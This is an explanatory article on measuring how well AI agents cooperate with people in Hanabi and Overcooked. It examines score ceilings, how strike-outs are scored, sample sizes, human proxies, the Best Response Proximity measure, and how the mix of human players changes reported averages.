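# Measuring how well AI agents play cooperative games with people: score ceilings, sample sizes and differing groups of players

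## The games, the partners and the measurement problem

A cooperative game gives all its players one shared score. Researchers in artificial intelligence use such games to test how well a computer program, called an agent, works with a person. The agent and the person play as a pair, and researchers judge the partnership by their score. Most of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards, and a research version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen.

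The scores are easy to record but hard to interpret, because they depend on the partner as well as the agent. In a two-player competitive game such as chess, an agent that follows an equilibrium strategy has a guaranteed worst case against any opponent. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *The Hanabi Challenge* that Hanabi offers no such guarantee, because the value of an agent's strategy depends on what its teammates do. An opponent's blunder can only help the agent, whereas a partner's blunder hurts both players. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrated this with a small decision tree in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. An agent built to assume that its partner always picks the best branch aims for a payoff of 8, but gets 1, the worst outcome in the tree, when the partner picks the other branch. Sixteen points in Hanabi may therefore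 be close to the best an agent could reach with a beginner but well short of what it could reach with an expert.

### Hanabi

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for every card on the stacks, so the maximum score is 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and sees the partner's hand but never their own.

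On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player spends one of eight shared hint tokens, names a colour or rank, and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. A played card joins its colour's stack if it is the next card in that colour's sequence; otherwise the pair loses the card and one of its three lives. The game ends when the pair completes all five stacks or loses its third life, or when each player has taken one more turn after the last card is drawn.

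Researchers score a strike-out, the loss of the third life, in two ways. The published rules give zero. Bard and colleagues followed them but noted that much earlier research had counted the cards played up to that point, so two laboratories can report different averages for identical play. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* that some shuffles make the maximum score of 25 impossible, however well the pair plays.

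Players have too few hints to identify every card. Bard and colleagues calculated that two players can give at most 29 hints, for 25 cards that must be played and that each have a colour and a rank. The players start with eight hint tokens and can recover four by completing stacks (completing the fifth ends the game). Discards can return at most 17 more. Of the 50 cards, 25 do not belong on the stacks, but at least eight of these are never discarded, because the players still hold ten cards when the deck runs out and can play at most two of them in the final turns.

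Players make up the shortfall by reading more into a hint than its literal content. If a partner spends a scarce token early in the game to point out a single red card, that card is probably playable, because the partner would otherwise have little reason to mention it. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, tested for this kind of inference by computing, before each play, the exact probability of failure for someone who used only the literal hints and the visible cards. Suppose hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to ranks 2 to 5, and eight unseen cards fit that description. If the red stack is at 1, the blue stack is at 3, and the eight cards include one red 2 and two blue 4s, then three are playable and the probability of failure is 5/8.

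In 425 games between people on the website hanab.live, plays failed about 26 percentage points less often than such calculations predicted. Taking hints literally, the safest card in hand would have failed 15.6% of the time on those turns, compared with 5.3% for the cards people chose. Fukushima and colleagues expect this group to lie near the upper end of human practice because the site's community publishes and teaches a system of signals. They also caution that a partner who merely tends to hint playable cards would produce a positive gap even without an agreed code.

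### Overcooked

In the version of Overcooked that Carroll and colleagues built, two players move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. Games in their experiments lasted 400 timesteps. Both players can see the whole grid, so the difficulty is in timing and dividing the work. Unlike Hanabi, where the maximum score is always 25, the most a pair can earn in Overcooked depends on the length of the game and the floor plan.

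Five floor plans, called layouts, pose different problems. In Cramped Room the players easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages each player has a shorter route to a different part of the job, so they do best by specialising. In Coordination Ring they must agree on how to travel around a loop. In Counter Circuit they benefit from passing onions across a counter, which is a less obvious strategy than carrying them. In Forced Coordination they must cooperate because neither player can deliver a soup alone. In the other layouts one player can earn points while the partner contributes little, so the same score can reflect different amounts of cooperation.

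### Partners and conventions

A convention is a shared understanding of what a move signals beyond its literal content. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, take the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who described a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with several possible solutions. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, provided everybody does it.

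Many experienced Hanabi players let a colour hint mean "play this card" and a rank hint mean "save this card", but the reverse is just as reasonable. Hu and Sadigh (2023) used these two conventions in an experiment in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*. Suppose Ann follows the first convention and Ben the reverse. Ben holds the last remaining red 3 while the red stack stands at 1, and Ann hints "three" so that he will keep it. Ben reads the hint as a request to play the card, and does so. The pair loses a life and the card. The red 3, 4 and 5 can now never score, so the pair can score at most 22. Either player would have done well with a partner who shared their convention.

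Hu and Sadigh trained one agent on each of two conventions, and both agents averaged almost 24 points with copies of themselves. Ten people then played one game with one of these agents, knowing nothing of its convention, and one game with the other after reading a description of its convention. They averaged 7.80 points in the uninformed games and 18.70 in the informed games. Most of that difference comes from strike-outs, which counted as zero and ended six of the ten uninformed games but only one of the ten informed games. Among the games that people finished, the averages were 19.5 and 20.8. Ten games per condition is a small sample, but the results suggest that a clash of conventions lowers scores mainly by causing more lost games, so the size of the measured effect depends on how strike-outs are scored.

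An agent's self-play score is its average with a copy of itself, and its cross-play score is its average with separately trained agents. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained a dozen agents with one learning method, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), varying the network design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 in self-play but only 2.52 in cross-play. In one mismatched pair, the first agent used a hint of a certain colour to prompt its partner to discard the first card, but the partner responded by playing the second.

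Cross-play scores depend heavily on which agents are used as partners. An earlier self-play agent that Hu and colleagues also tested averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random seed, but only 9.15 with 20 members of a board game club. So a good cross-play score does not necessarily carry over to people. Fukushima and Puphal also observe that a drop in score after a change of partner shows that a convention existed, but not what it was.

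Ad hoc play, or zero-shot play, means playing with a new partner without agreeing on a strategy beforehand, though usage varies. Dizdarević and colleagues use "zero-shot coordination" only for partners that come from the same training algorithm, and "ad hoc play" when the partner may come from anywhere, as with a human. Bard and colleagues proposed an easier ad hoc test in which the agent first receives ten recorded games that its future teammates played with each other.

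How an agent plays can affect how well people play with it. Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed about 2,000 games between people and three older rule-based agents. Based only on the literal meaning of the hints, the plays people attempted should have failed at similar rates with all three agents, between 38 and 41% of the time. The actual failure rate was lowest, at 14.4%, with an agent that chose each hint to prompt a particular action, and highest, at 34.4%, with an agent that gave informative hints without considering what action they would prompt.

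Bard and colleagues compared their agents with hand-written programs instead of people, citing the difficulty of recruiting players and collecting enough games before they tire. Records of online games are biased because players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach. Many researchers therefore replace the human partner with a human proxy, a program trained on records of human play. Carroll and colleagues built theirs from about 16 recorded games between people per layout. They split the records in half, trained one imitation on each half, and used one to train agents and the other to test them. Agents trained only with themselves or with other agents did much worse with the proxy than in self-play. They also did worse than agents trained on human data, both with the proxy and, less markedly, with real people.

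### The Johns Hopkins challenge

In 2021 the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a US research centre, asked its staff to build Hanabi agents that would score well with people. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes the contest and the winning agent. Four of the seven agents came from the laboratory. The three from outside were Rainbow, a general learning agent; Fireflower, a hand-written program; and an agent that Kantack labelled SAD "off-belief", after a training method meant to stop an agent from relying on private codes. Each of 21 people was to play two games with every agent.

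None of the agents had trained with these people. Each agent started every game with no memory of earlier ones, but the people could remember them. The organisers hid the agents' identities behind labels such as "Agent A", but the labels stayed the same, and Kantack acknowledged that a player could adjust in the second game to what had happened in the first. For the people, therefore, only half the planned games were first meetings.

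The winner was Kantack's own agent, Cyclone. It scores every legal move on 12 factors that human players consider, such as the chance that a card is playable or the number of hint tokens left, and picks the move with the highest weighted total. Kantack first tuned the weights to imitate 376 decisions from his own games, matching 64.2% of them. He then searched for the weights that scored best when partnered with this imitation. The resulting agent discards more readily than the imitation, which he interpreted as leaving its partner fewer discards to make.

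Cyclone averaged 16.5 points with the human players, about 4 more than SAD "off-belief", which Kantack considered the previous best agent for playing with people.

The number of games behind that average is uncertain. Two games with each of 21 people would make 42 per agent, but Kantack's caption to his chart of the results gives 49 or more for each agent shown. A news article from Johns Hopkins APL gives 40 games for the laboratory's own agents. The article may have rounded 42 to 40, since it also says Cyclone learned from 500 recorded moves and reached 70% accuracy, where Kantack reported 376 moves and 64.2%. A count of 49 or more would mean either that some people played more than their two games or that the chart includes games from outside the planned schedule.

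Going from 40 games to 49 narrows a simple error margin on the mean by only about a tenth. Who played the extra games matters more, because if a few keen players supplied them, the average gives extra weight to those players' skill.

Cyclone's average of 16.5 is 66% of the printed maximum, but that percentage is of little use for judging the agent because some decks make 25 impossible and most people make mistakes that no partner can repair. Kantack wrote that the upper limit of scores with people is unclear and can vary between groups. If the best conceivable agent would have averaged 17 with these 21 players, Cyclone had almost no room to improve, but if it would have averaged 22, the remaining gap was larger than Cyclone's lead over SAD "off-belief".

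The answer also depends on who the agent is for. Kantack did not break down the scores by the players' experience, and an average lead of 4 points could be a lead of 8 with half the players and none with the rest. Someone choosing an agent for beginners would want to know whether it leads when playing with them.

SAD "off-belief" was trained without human data, while Cyclone had practised with an imitation of a person, so Cyclone's lead is better evidence of that difference in preparation than of how close it came to an ideal partner. The best earlier average that Kantack cited, 15.8, came from the board game club, where Hu and colleagues let pairs keep their points after a strike-out. Kantack did not state which rule the 2021 contest used, so it is unclear whether 16.5 is an improvement. The laboratory also reported that Cyclone outscored human-only teams, although Kantack cited an average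 of 17 for human pairs online.

The remaining difficulty is the precision of the result. Kantack's chart has 95% confidence intervals, but 42 or 49 games from 21 people provide less information than the same number of games from separate people if some players consistently score higher than others. Luck with the cards adds to the uncertainty. Hu and colleagues considered the deck important enough to give both of their agents the same shuffles. In the Johns Hopkins design, each person played two games with each agent, so one bad shuffle could affect half of the evidence about that pairing.

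## What the highest possible score could mean

Cyclone's 16.5 points fall short of several ceilings. The rules of Hanabi cap every game at 25, and some shuffled decks cap it lower. Two programs trained together average close to 25. A particular person's ceiling is the score they would average with the partner who suits them best. The last ceiling is the highest average any single agent could reach across a whole group of people.

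Each of these ceilings is no higher than the one before, because it adds a constraint. The ceiling set by the rules allows any order of cards. The deck ceiling fixes the order but lets the players see their own hands. The ceiling for two programs hides those hands again but allows any pair of strategies. The ceiling for a person fixes one of those strategies as that person's, and the group ceiling also requires the same agent to play with everyone in the group.

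### The rules and the deck

Cooking time sets a rough upper limit on scores in Overcooked, which has no fixed maximum like Hanabi's 25. Each soup occupies a pot for 20 timesteps, so a kitchen with one pot can produce at most 20 soups, worth 400 points, in a game of 400 timesteps.

*Hanabi*, a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University (van den Bergh, 2015), showed that a shuffle can make a score of 25 impossible in at least two ways. In one, all the 4s and 5s lie on top of the deck, and one player picks up the five 5s while the other picks up only 4s. The pair can safely discard duplicate 4s, but they end up holding one 4 and one 5 of every colour, which fills their hands with cards they can't play. Once they run out of hints, they have to give up a card they need.

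The deck can also run out too soon. If all fifteen 1s are at the bottom, nobody can play a card successfully until someone draws the first 1, leaving 14 cards in the deck. Players draw a card after each play, so two players can make at most 14 plays by the time the deck is empty and one more each after that, for a maximum score of 16.

A deck allows a score of 25 if players who could see all the cards could reach it. *Hanabi is NP-hard, Even for Cheaters who Look at Their Cards* (2016) shows that, even with every card visible, deciding this is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. The result concerns versions of the game with any number of colours and ranks, so a computer may still find the answer quickly for many ordinary 50-card decks.

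Van den Bergh could count the solvable decks only for much smaller games, because the full game has far too many possible orders. With one player, one colour and the usual ten cards of that colour, 87.8% of the possible orders allow a complete stack when the player holds five cards. The rest fail because the deck runs out. That percentage does not carry over to the full game. He suggested estimating the full game's share of solvable decks by simulation and left that to later work.

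Results from trained agents limit how many decks in the full game can be unsolvable, because any deck on which agents score 25 must be solvable. *Field-Time Transformers* (2026), which introduces a neural network design for games with hidden information, reports three training runs for two-player Hanabi. In the best run, the agents scored 25 in 85.3% of 5,000 games, so at most about 15% of two-player decks can be unsolvable, give or take a percentage point. The true share is probably smaller, since agents that cannot see their own cards will also miss 25 on some solvable decks. With three players, the same design scored 25 in about 97% of games, so at most about 3% of three-player decks can be unsolvable.

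*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) points out that no strategy can have an expected score of 25, because such decks exist. The best two-player run averaged 24.79, so the average of the best scores that decks allow must be at least about that high, which is roughly 0.2 points below 25 at most. Cyclone was 8.5 points short, so unsolvable decks explain almost none of that gap, although one very bad deck could still distort the result of a small test.

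### Two programs trained together

Scores for two programs playing together have usually been compared with the 24.61 points achieved by SPARTA, a search method. SPARTA starts from a blueprint, a complete strategy given to both players. On its turn, the searching program considers the hands it might be holding and estimates the final score for each of about 20 possible moves, assuming that its partner will follow the blueprint afterwards. It departs from the blueprint if another move has a higher expected score.

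*Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) compared SPARTA with a method that retrains the strategy during the game. The blueprint alone averaged 24.23. When both players searched, SPARTA raised this to 24.61 and the retraining method to 24.62. Each average came from 2,000 games and had a standard error of 0.02 or 0.03, so the 0.01 difference between the two methods is too small to show which is better.

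Those figures were already close to the ceiling, so the researchers cut the supply of hint tokens from eight to two to make differences easier to see. The blueprint's average fell to 22.99, and the gap between the two search methods widened. The difference was clearest in their share of perfect games, which was 27% for SPARTA and 31% for the retraining method.

The record for the standard game has risen since then. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports 24.65 over 10,000 games for a search system named Ataraxos, and *Field-Time Transformers* reports 24.79. SPARTA's 24.61 was therefore a lower bound on what two programs can achieve. The ceiling is between 24.79 and 25.

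We can't tell from these figures what score a person could reach, because the programs can coordinate in ways people cannot. When both players used the retraining method, the search took about 180 seconds a move and included 10,000 training steps. It relied only on information both players had, so each could in principle have repeated it and reached the same answer. To save effort, the researchers ran it once and gave both players the result. A human partner can neither repeat the search nor receive its result.

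### One person, or a whole group

J(π, h) is the expected score of agent π with person h, averaged over shuffles and any randomness in how the two play. The best response to h is the agent with the highest J(π, h), and that score is the ceiling for h.

This ceiling can be very low. Bard and colleagues describe an extreme case in which neither player tries to communicate and each ignores what the other's hints might mean. Neither can gain by changing alone, since there is no use in sending signals to someone who ignores them or looking for signals that nobody sends, but the pair would do much better if both changed. An agent paired with such a person could reach the ceiling for that person and still score badly.

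For a group of n people, the best single agent can never beat the average of the individual ceilings:

max over π of [J(π, h₁) + … + J(π, hₙ)] / n ≤ [max over π of J(π, h₁) + … + max over π of J(π, hₙ)] / n

The proof is that any agent π scores at most each person's ceiling when playing with that person, so its average over the group is at most the average of the ceilings. This bound also applies to the best agent, which reaches it only if it is a best response to everyone in the group at once.

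Conventions can make the gap large. Suppose half the players use a colour hint to mean "play this card" and half use a rank hint to mean the same thing. An agent that shares a player's convention averages 20 points with that player, and an agent with the opposite convention averages 8. An agent that gives only hints both kinds of player read correctly averages 15 with everyone.

| Agent | With colour players | With rank players | Group average |
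|---|---|---|---|
| Colour convention | 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Rank convention | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| Compromise | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| A matched agent for each player | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If no other agent does better, the group ceiling is 15 and the average of the individual ceilings is 20. The compromise agent has then reached 100% of the group ceiling and 75% of the individual average. The right comparison is 15 for a developer who must ship one fixed agent to strangers, but 20 if the product can ask its users which convention they prefer.

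The group ceiling also depends on the mix of players. If a share p of them use the colour convention, the colour agent averages 8 + 12p, which exceeds 15 when p is above 7/12, or about 58%. The best agent for a group can still do poorly with some of its members. In a group with 80% colour players, the colour agent averages 17.6, the highest of the three, but scores only 8 with the other 20%.

### What an agent could gain by adapting

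An agent that remembers its partner can close part of the gap. Suppose it plays the compromise strategy in the first game, works out the person's convention from their moves, and matches it from then on. Over N games with the same person it averages 20 − 5/N, which is 17.5 over two games, 19 over five and 19.5 over ten.

Mistakes reduce the gain from adapting. If the agent misreads the convention with probability e and never notices, its later games average 20 − 12e. At a 10% error rate, later games average 18.8 and a five-game session averages about 18.0. Adapting no longer helps if the agent misreads the convention more than about 42% of the time.

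The compromise strategy might also keep the agent from learning which convention a person uses, because someone who gets only unambiguous hints may never reveal how they would read an ambiguous one. In that case, the agent could gamble on the colour convention in the first game. It would average 14 instead of 15 in that game, but the result would show which convention the person uses. Over two games it would average 17 per game, still 2 points more than if it kept to the compromise.

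The inequality still holds for agents that adapt. A strategy is a rule for responding to everything seen so far, so a series of games with one person can count as one long game, and an agent that learns during it is still following a single strategy. But the ceiling rises with the number of games and with how much the agent may remember. In the Johns Hopkins contest, agents could adapt only within a game. If they had been allowed to remember earlier games, the ceiling would have been higher with the same 21 people.

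### Why nobody can compute a real person's ceiling

Finding a best response by training takes a huge number of games. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), which describes an attempt to build a Hanabi agent for human partners, used 250,000 simulated games for a single round of training. At twenty minutes a game, a person would have to play non-stop for about nine and a half years to complete that many.

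Time is only part of the problem. Researchers can return a program to an earlier position, with the same cards and memory, and see how it would have responded to a different hint, but a person would remember the first attempt. People also learn the game, get used to the agent and become tired. J(π, h) is therefore different by the two-hundredth game, and the best response to a person may change during the test.

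Researchers can try several agents and note which does best. The best agent's true average is a lower bound on the ceiling, since the ceiling is the maximum over all possible agents, including those nobody has built. But researchers observe only an estimate of that average, and choosing the highest of several estimates tends to pick one that is too high by chance. Suppose seven agents all truly average 15 points with a group, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 1 point. The highest estimate will be about 16.4 on average. If no agent could average more than 15 with these people, that figure would be above the ceiling. Estimating the winning agent's average from new games alone removes this bias, and the lower end of a confidence interval from those games is a safer bound than their average.

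A lower bound also applies only to the people who produced it. Kantack took the 17-point average of human pairs on hanab.live as a sign that agents had room to improve. That inference is reasonable for members of the site, because if they average 17 with each other, a suitable partner can average at least 17 with them. But the 21 people who played with Cyclone may not have known the signals taught on that site, so the average does not show that any partner could have reached 17 with them.

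Researchers can estimate the highest possible score with a person by training a model of that person and computing the best response to the model. The estimate can be too high, partly because the model may be a better partner than the people it imitates. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* describes a model trained to imitate people using about 240,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena. The model predicted 63.6% of human moves in games it had not seen. The recorded games averaged 15.88 points, but two copies of the model playing together averaged 19.72. The copies probably scored higher partly because they interpret every hint in the same way, while two strangers on a website do not.

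The researchers then used search to strengthen the imitation, with a penalty for departing from human play. Weaker penalties produced higher scores, so a ceiling computed with this kind of partner depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

The other reason applies even to a model that is right on average. Suppose two agents would each average 16 with the real person, and the model puts one at 18 and the other at 14. The errors average to zero, but anyone who picks the agent with the higher predicted score and reports that score gets 18, which is 2 points too high. Training a best response makes the overestimate worse, because it compares a vast number of strategies and picks one that scores unusually well with the model, including by exploiting habits that the real person does not have.

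The estimated ceiling may also be too low if the model plays worse than the person or cannot learn from one game to the next as the person would. So a best response to a model gives neither an upper nor a lower bound for the person unless researchers test the agent with that person, which gives another estimated lower bound.

### Best Response Proximity

When the partner is a program, none of these obstacles applies, and researchers can train an approximate best response. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, turned this into a measure called Best Response Proximity. For each test partner h, they divide the agent's score by the score of a program B(h) trained as the best response to that partner:

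proximity with partner h = J(π, h) / J(B(h), h)

A ratio of 1 means the agent did as well as the trained best response. The paper combines the ratios for different partners using the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters and averages the rest. The paper also recommends reporting a 95% confidence interval and the range of the middle half of the ratios.

Each candidate test partner is trained at the same time as its approximate best response. The partner receives the game's ordinary reward plus bonuses or penalties for particular events, which give it distinctive habits. The player learning the best response receives only the ordinary reward. Both learn through proximal policy optimisation, a standard training method that improves a strategy in small steps.

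From these candidates, Wang and colleagues select partners whose best responses differ as much as possible, because partners with different habits may still require the same behaviour from the agent. They then add weaker versions of the selected partners, taken from earlier in training. The best response scores about half as much with these weaker versions.

Dividing each score by the best response's score prevents strong partners from dominating the result. Suppose the best responses to a weak and a strong partner score 10 and 20. Agent A scores 8 with the weak partner and 12 with the strong one, while agent B scores 6 and 15. B has the higher average score, 10.5 to 10, but A has the higher average proximity, 0.70 to 0.675. Both rankings are valid, but proximity counts a point gained with the weak partner twice as much as a point gained with the strong one.

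Using this measure, Wang and colleagues found that existing training methods came closer to the best response with the weaker half of their Overcooked partners than with the stronger half. The methods differed little on the Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages layouts. They differed more when the researchers added several recipes or layouts that required more interaction, much as the search methods in Hanabi had differed more when hints were scarce.

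As a check, they ranked five training methods by their scores with people in two Overcooked layouts. The rank correlation between this order and the order from their test partners was 0.90 in Coordination Ring and 1.00 in Counter Circuit. With a human proxy in place of the test partners, it was 0.90 and 0.60. The test partners therefore matched the order with people more closely than the proxy did in only one layout, and with five methods, a single swap between neighbours lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.90. The check also covers only the order of the methods, so an agent with a proximity of 0.8 could still score much more than 20% below the best score attainable with a real person.

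The measure depends on how good the trained best response is. If training reaches only 160 points with a partner with whom 200 is possible, an agent that also scores 160 gets 1.0 instead of 0.8, and one that scores 180 gets more than 1. With a very weak partner, the ratio is erratic. If the best response delivers two soups in a game of Overcooked, one soup more or less changes the agent's proximity by 0.5. If the best response delivers none, the ratio is undefined.

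The interquartile mean can also hide failures. If an agent has a proximity of 0.9 with six partners and 0 with two others, the two zeros fall in the lowest quarter, which the interquartile mean leaves out. The result is 0.9, while the ordinary mean is 0.675. Anyone who wants to know whether an agent fails completely with some users needs to see its proximity for every partner.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their partners may not represent those an agent will meet in use, because a designer has to choose the rewarded events by hand and cannot anticipate every situation. With real people, the formula cannot be calculated because nobody can train B(h), which leaves it without a denominator. Researchers can substitute some other partner's score, but they are then comparing the agent with that partner rather than measuring its distance from a ceiling.

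### How strike-out scoring changes the scale

The way strike-outs are scored doesn't affect the maximum of 25 or the deck ceiling, because players who can see every card never need to make a third wrong play. The ceilings for two programs, for one person and for a group all depend on the scoring rule. If pairs keep their points after a strike-out instead of scoring zero under the published rules, their average score rises by the share of games that end in a strike-out, multiplied by the average number of points on the table when those games end.

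Suppose a bold agent plays ten games with people. Seven finish with 19 points, and three end in strike-outs after the pair has scored 12. The agent averages 16.9 if pairs keep their points after a strike-out and 13.3 if those games score zero. A cautious agent that finishes every game with 15 points averages 15 under both rules. The same games therefore put the bold agent 1.9 points ahead under the first rule and 1.7 points behind under the second.

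Scoring strike-outs as zero also affects the size of experimental effects. Hu and Sadigh's pairs averaged 7.80 points in uninformed games and 18.70 in informed games, with six strike-outs in the first set of ten games and one in the second. If each strike-out had happened with 10 points on the table and the pairs had kept them, the averages would have been 13.8 and 19.7. The benefit of knowing the convention would have been 5.9 points instead of 10.9.

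The scoring rule also changes the bottom of the scale. Van den Bergh noted that completely random play averages close to zero under the published rules, because it almost always ends in a strike-out. If pairs keep their points after a strike-out, random play scores the points it earned before then. A percentage of the maximum, or a proximity of 0.5, therefore means something different under each rule.

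Rescoring old games does not fully solve the problem, because the rule also changes what good play is. For example, a pair might have 15 points and one life left on the last turn, and the player might hold a card with a 70% chance of being playable. Under the published rules, playing it gives an expected score of 0.7 × 16 = 11.2, so it is better to hold back and keep 15. The card is worth playing only if its chance of success is above 15/16, or about 94%. If the pair keeps its points after a strike-out, playing gives 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 15 = 15.7, and any chance of success makes it worthwhile. An agent that is the best response to a person under one rule can therefore be a poor partner for the same person under the other.

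Readers cannot put published averages on one scale without knowing how each study scores games in which a pair strikes out, and how many such games there were. Dizdarević and colleagues score these games as zero in their benchmark, which uses human proxies as partners, whereas Hu and colleagues let the board game club's pairs keep their points in the Other-Play experiment. If a study reports how often pairs struck out and how many points they had at the time, readers can calculate the average under both rules, but they still cannot tell how the same people would have played under the other rule.

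## Choosing the human players

Published averages also depend on who plays. Pairs on the website Board Game Arena average 15.88 points at two-player Hanabi, while pairs on hanab.live who use a system of signals called the H-group conventions average 23.09. This gap of about 7 points is larger than Cyclone's 4-point lead over SAD "off-belief", so the choice of human players can affect a score more than the choice of agent.

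The lower figure comes from the roughly 240,000 games used to train the imitation model in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, which included every game from a certain period. The higher one comes from the 101,096 games that Dizdarević and colleagues collected to train their human proxies, whose scores have a standard deviation of only 2.16. Kantack reported an average of 17 for pairs on hanab.live, so even two figures for the same website differ by 6 points.

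Skill probably explains part of the gap, since expert players tend to use sites other than Board Game Arena. Conventions may explain more of it. Dizdarević and colleagues describe the H-group conventions as a collection of techniques that players learn and combine. Two players who have studied them therefore start with more in common than two strangers on Board Game Arena, who may share only the rules. Many advanced players also choose partners they know and discuss their games afterwards, so some of their scores reflect established partnerships.

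The hanab.live collection probably leaves out games that scored zero. Its lowest score is 1, although a strike-out counts as zero, and it is unlikely that no pair struck out in 101,096 games. The true average would be 20.8 if the missing games were 10% of the total, and 17, the same as Kantack's figure, if they were 26%. Kantack took his figure from an anonymous manuscript and did not describe the games or the scoring rule behind it.

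Bard and colleagues pointed out that abandoned games can bias average scores. The average rises if a website deletes these games, because the pairs that stay to the end are the ones doing well, and falls if the website records the points scored so far. The shortest game in the hanab.live collection lasted two turns, too few to lose three lives or run out of cards, so the collection contains at least one unfinished game.

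A record score is weak evidence of an agent's skill when the gaps between groups are this large. Kantack called Cyclone's 16.5 a record because earlier agents had averaged 15.8 with a board game club and 15 with another group. The 0.7-point improvement over the higher score is a tenth of the gap between Board Game Arena and the H-group players. Cyclone's lead over SAD "off-belief" is better evidence, because both agents played with the same pool of 21 people.

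### The first piKL3 experiment

An experiment in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* shows how much the result can depend on who plays. The researchers compared two AI agents with human experts by pairing each with players from a mixed group. The simpler agent, BR-BC, learned by trial and error to score as highly as possible when partnered with a plain imitation of Board Game Arena players. The other agent, piKL3, trained with imitations of varying skill and was penalized for moves that people rarely make. It also searches ahead during play to avoid severe mistakes.

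The researchers looked for players, whom they called testers, through Reddit's board game section, the Board Game Arena forum, Twitter and Facebook advertisements. They also posted invitations on two popular Discord channels where enthusiasts discuss conventions and organise tournaments. Testers who completed their games received a $40 or $80 gift card. The human experts came from a well-known Discord group, had each played for more than 500 hours, and earned money in proportion to the time they spent waiting and playing.

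Each tester booked a session of 45 to 60 minutes and played with BR-BC, piKL3 and one expert who was available, in random order. The games ran on a modified copy of hanab.live without chat, spectators or replays, and the system gave every player a random username. The agents paused before each move so that their speed would not reveal that they were AI, and they paused longer when several moves looked about equally good.

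The 56 testers placed themselves in one of four groups, from newcomers who had just learned the rules to experts who had played extensively. Games that ended in a strike-out scored zero. The table gives each average score with its standard error.

| Testers | With human experts | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
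| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediates (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

Over the whole group, piKL3 was a better partner than the human experts by 2.6 points. It led them by 5.4 points with beginners and by 4.0 with intermediates, but trailed them by 3.9 with experts. The researchers suggest that experts find each other easy to predict because their community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions. They add that the agents learned from Board Game Arena, where such players are scarce.

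Strike-outs account for most of these differences, as a rough calculation from the table shows. Suppose a share q of the games in one cell score zero and all the others score m. The average is then (1 − q)m and the variance is q(1 − q)m², which gives

m = average + variance / average

For beginners with human experts, the standard error of 2.65 implies a standard deviation of about 2.65 × √17 = 10.9. The formula then gives an average score in completed games, m, of about 22, so roughly 7 of the 17 games were completed and 10 were strike-outs. With piKL3, the same beginners completed about 11 games, also averaging around 22 points. The agent's lead with beginners therefore comes almost entirely from losing about four fewer games.

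The same calculation for every group gives estimates of about 20 strike-outs in 56 games with the human experts and 13 with piKL3. Completed games averaged between 22 and 23 points with both. The calculation is approximate because it ignores variation among completed games, but the averages and standard errors make a very different split between strike-outs and completed games unlikely.

Strike-outs could explain much of the 7-point gap between the two websites, because the hanab.live collection is missing games that scored zero. If Board Game Arena pairs averaged 22 points in the games they completed, a strike-out rate of 28% would produce their average of 15.88. But experts seem to strike out less often. None of the 14 games between expert testers and human experts can have scored zero, because a zero would have made the standard error larger than the reported 0.60. Those pairs averaged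 23 points without knowing who their partner was, so people who share conventions do not need a familiar partner to score that highly.

### Changing the mix of players

The overall average in the table is for a group of 4% newcomers, 30% beginners, 41% intermediates and 25% experts. That mix depended on who saw the invitations and accepted. The average for a different mix can be estimated by multiplying each group's average by its share of the new mix and adding the results.

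Suppose someone had recruited mainly through a club for serious players and ended up with 10% beginners, 20% intermediates and 70% experts:

human experts: 0.1 × 9.12 + 0.2 × 14.57 + 0.7 × 23.14 ≈ 20.0

piKL3: 0.1 × 14.47 + 0.2 × 18.52 + 0.7 × 19.29 ≈ 18.7

The human partner now leads by 1.4 points, although nobody played differently. If the other groups keep their original proportions to each other, the lead switches from one partner to the other when experts make up about 55% of the players. The exact percentage is uncertain because the groups are small, but reporting only the overall average would have hidden the possibility of a reversal.

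The mix of players also affects which agent scores higher. BR-BC had the higher average with beginners and intermediates, while piKL3 did with newcomers and experts. In a group of half beginners and half intermediates, BR-BC would average 17.2 and piKL3 16.5.

Even the two newcomers affected the comparison between the agents. Across all 56 games, piKL3 collected 25 more points than BR-BC, and 20 of those came from one newcomer's game. The newcomers' scores with piKL3 must have been 0 and 20, because no other pair of whole numbers fits their average of 10.00 and standard error of 7.07. Without the newcomers, both agents would have averaged 17.4. The researchers did not consider the difference between the agents significant.

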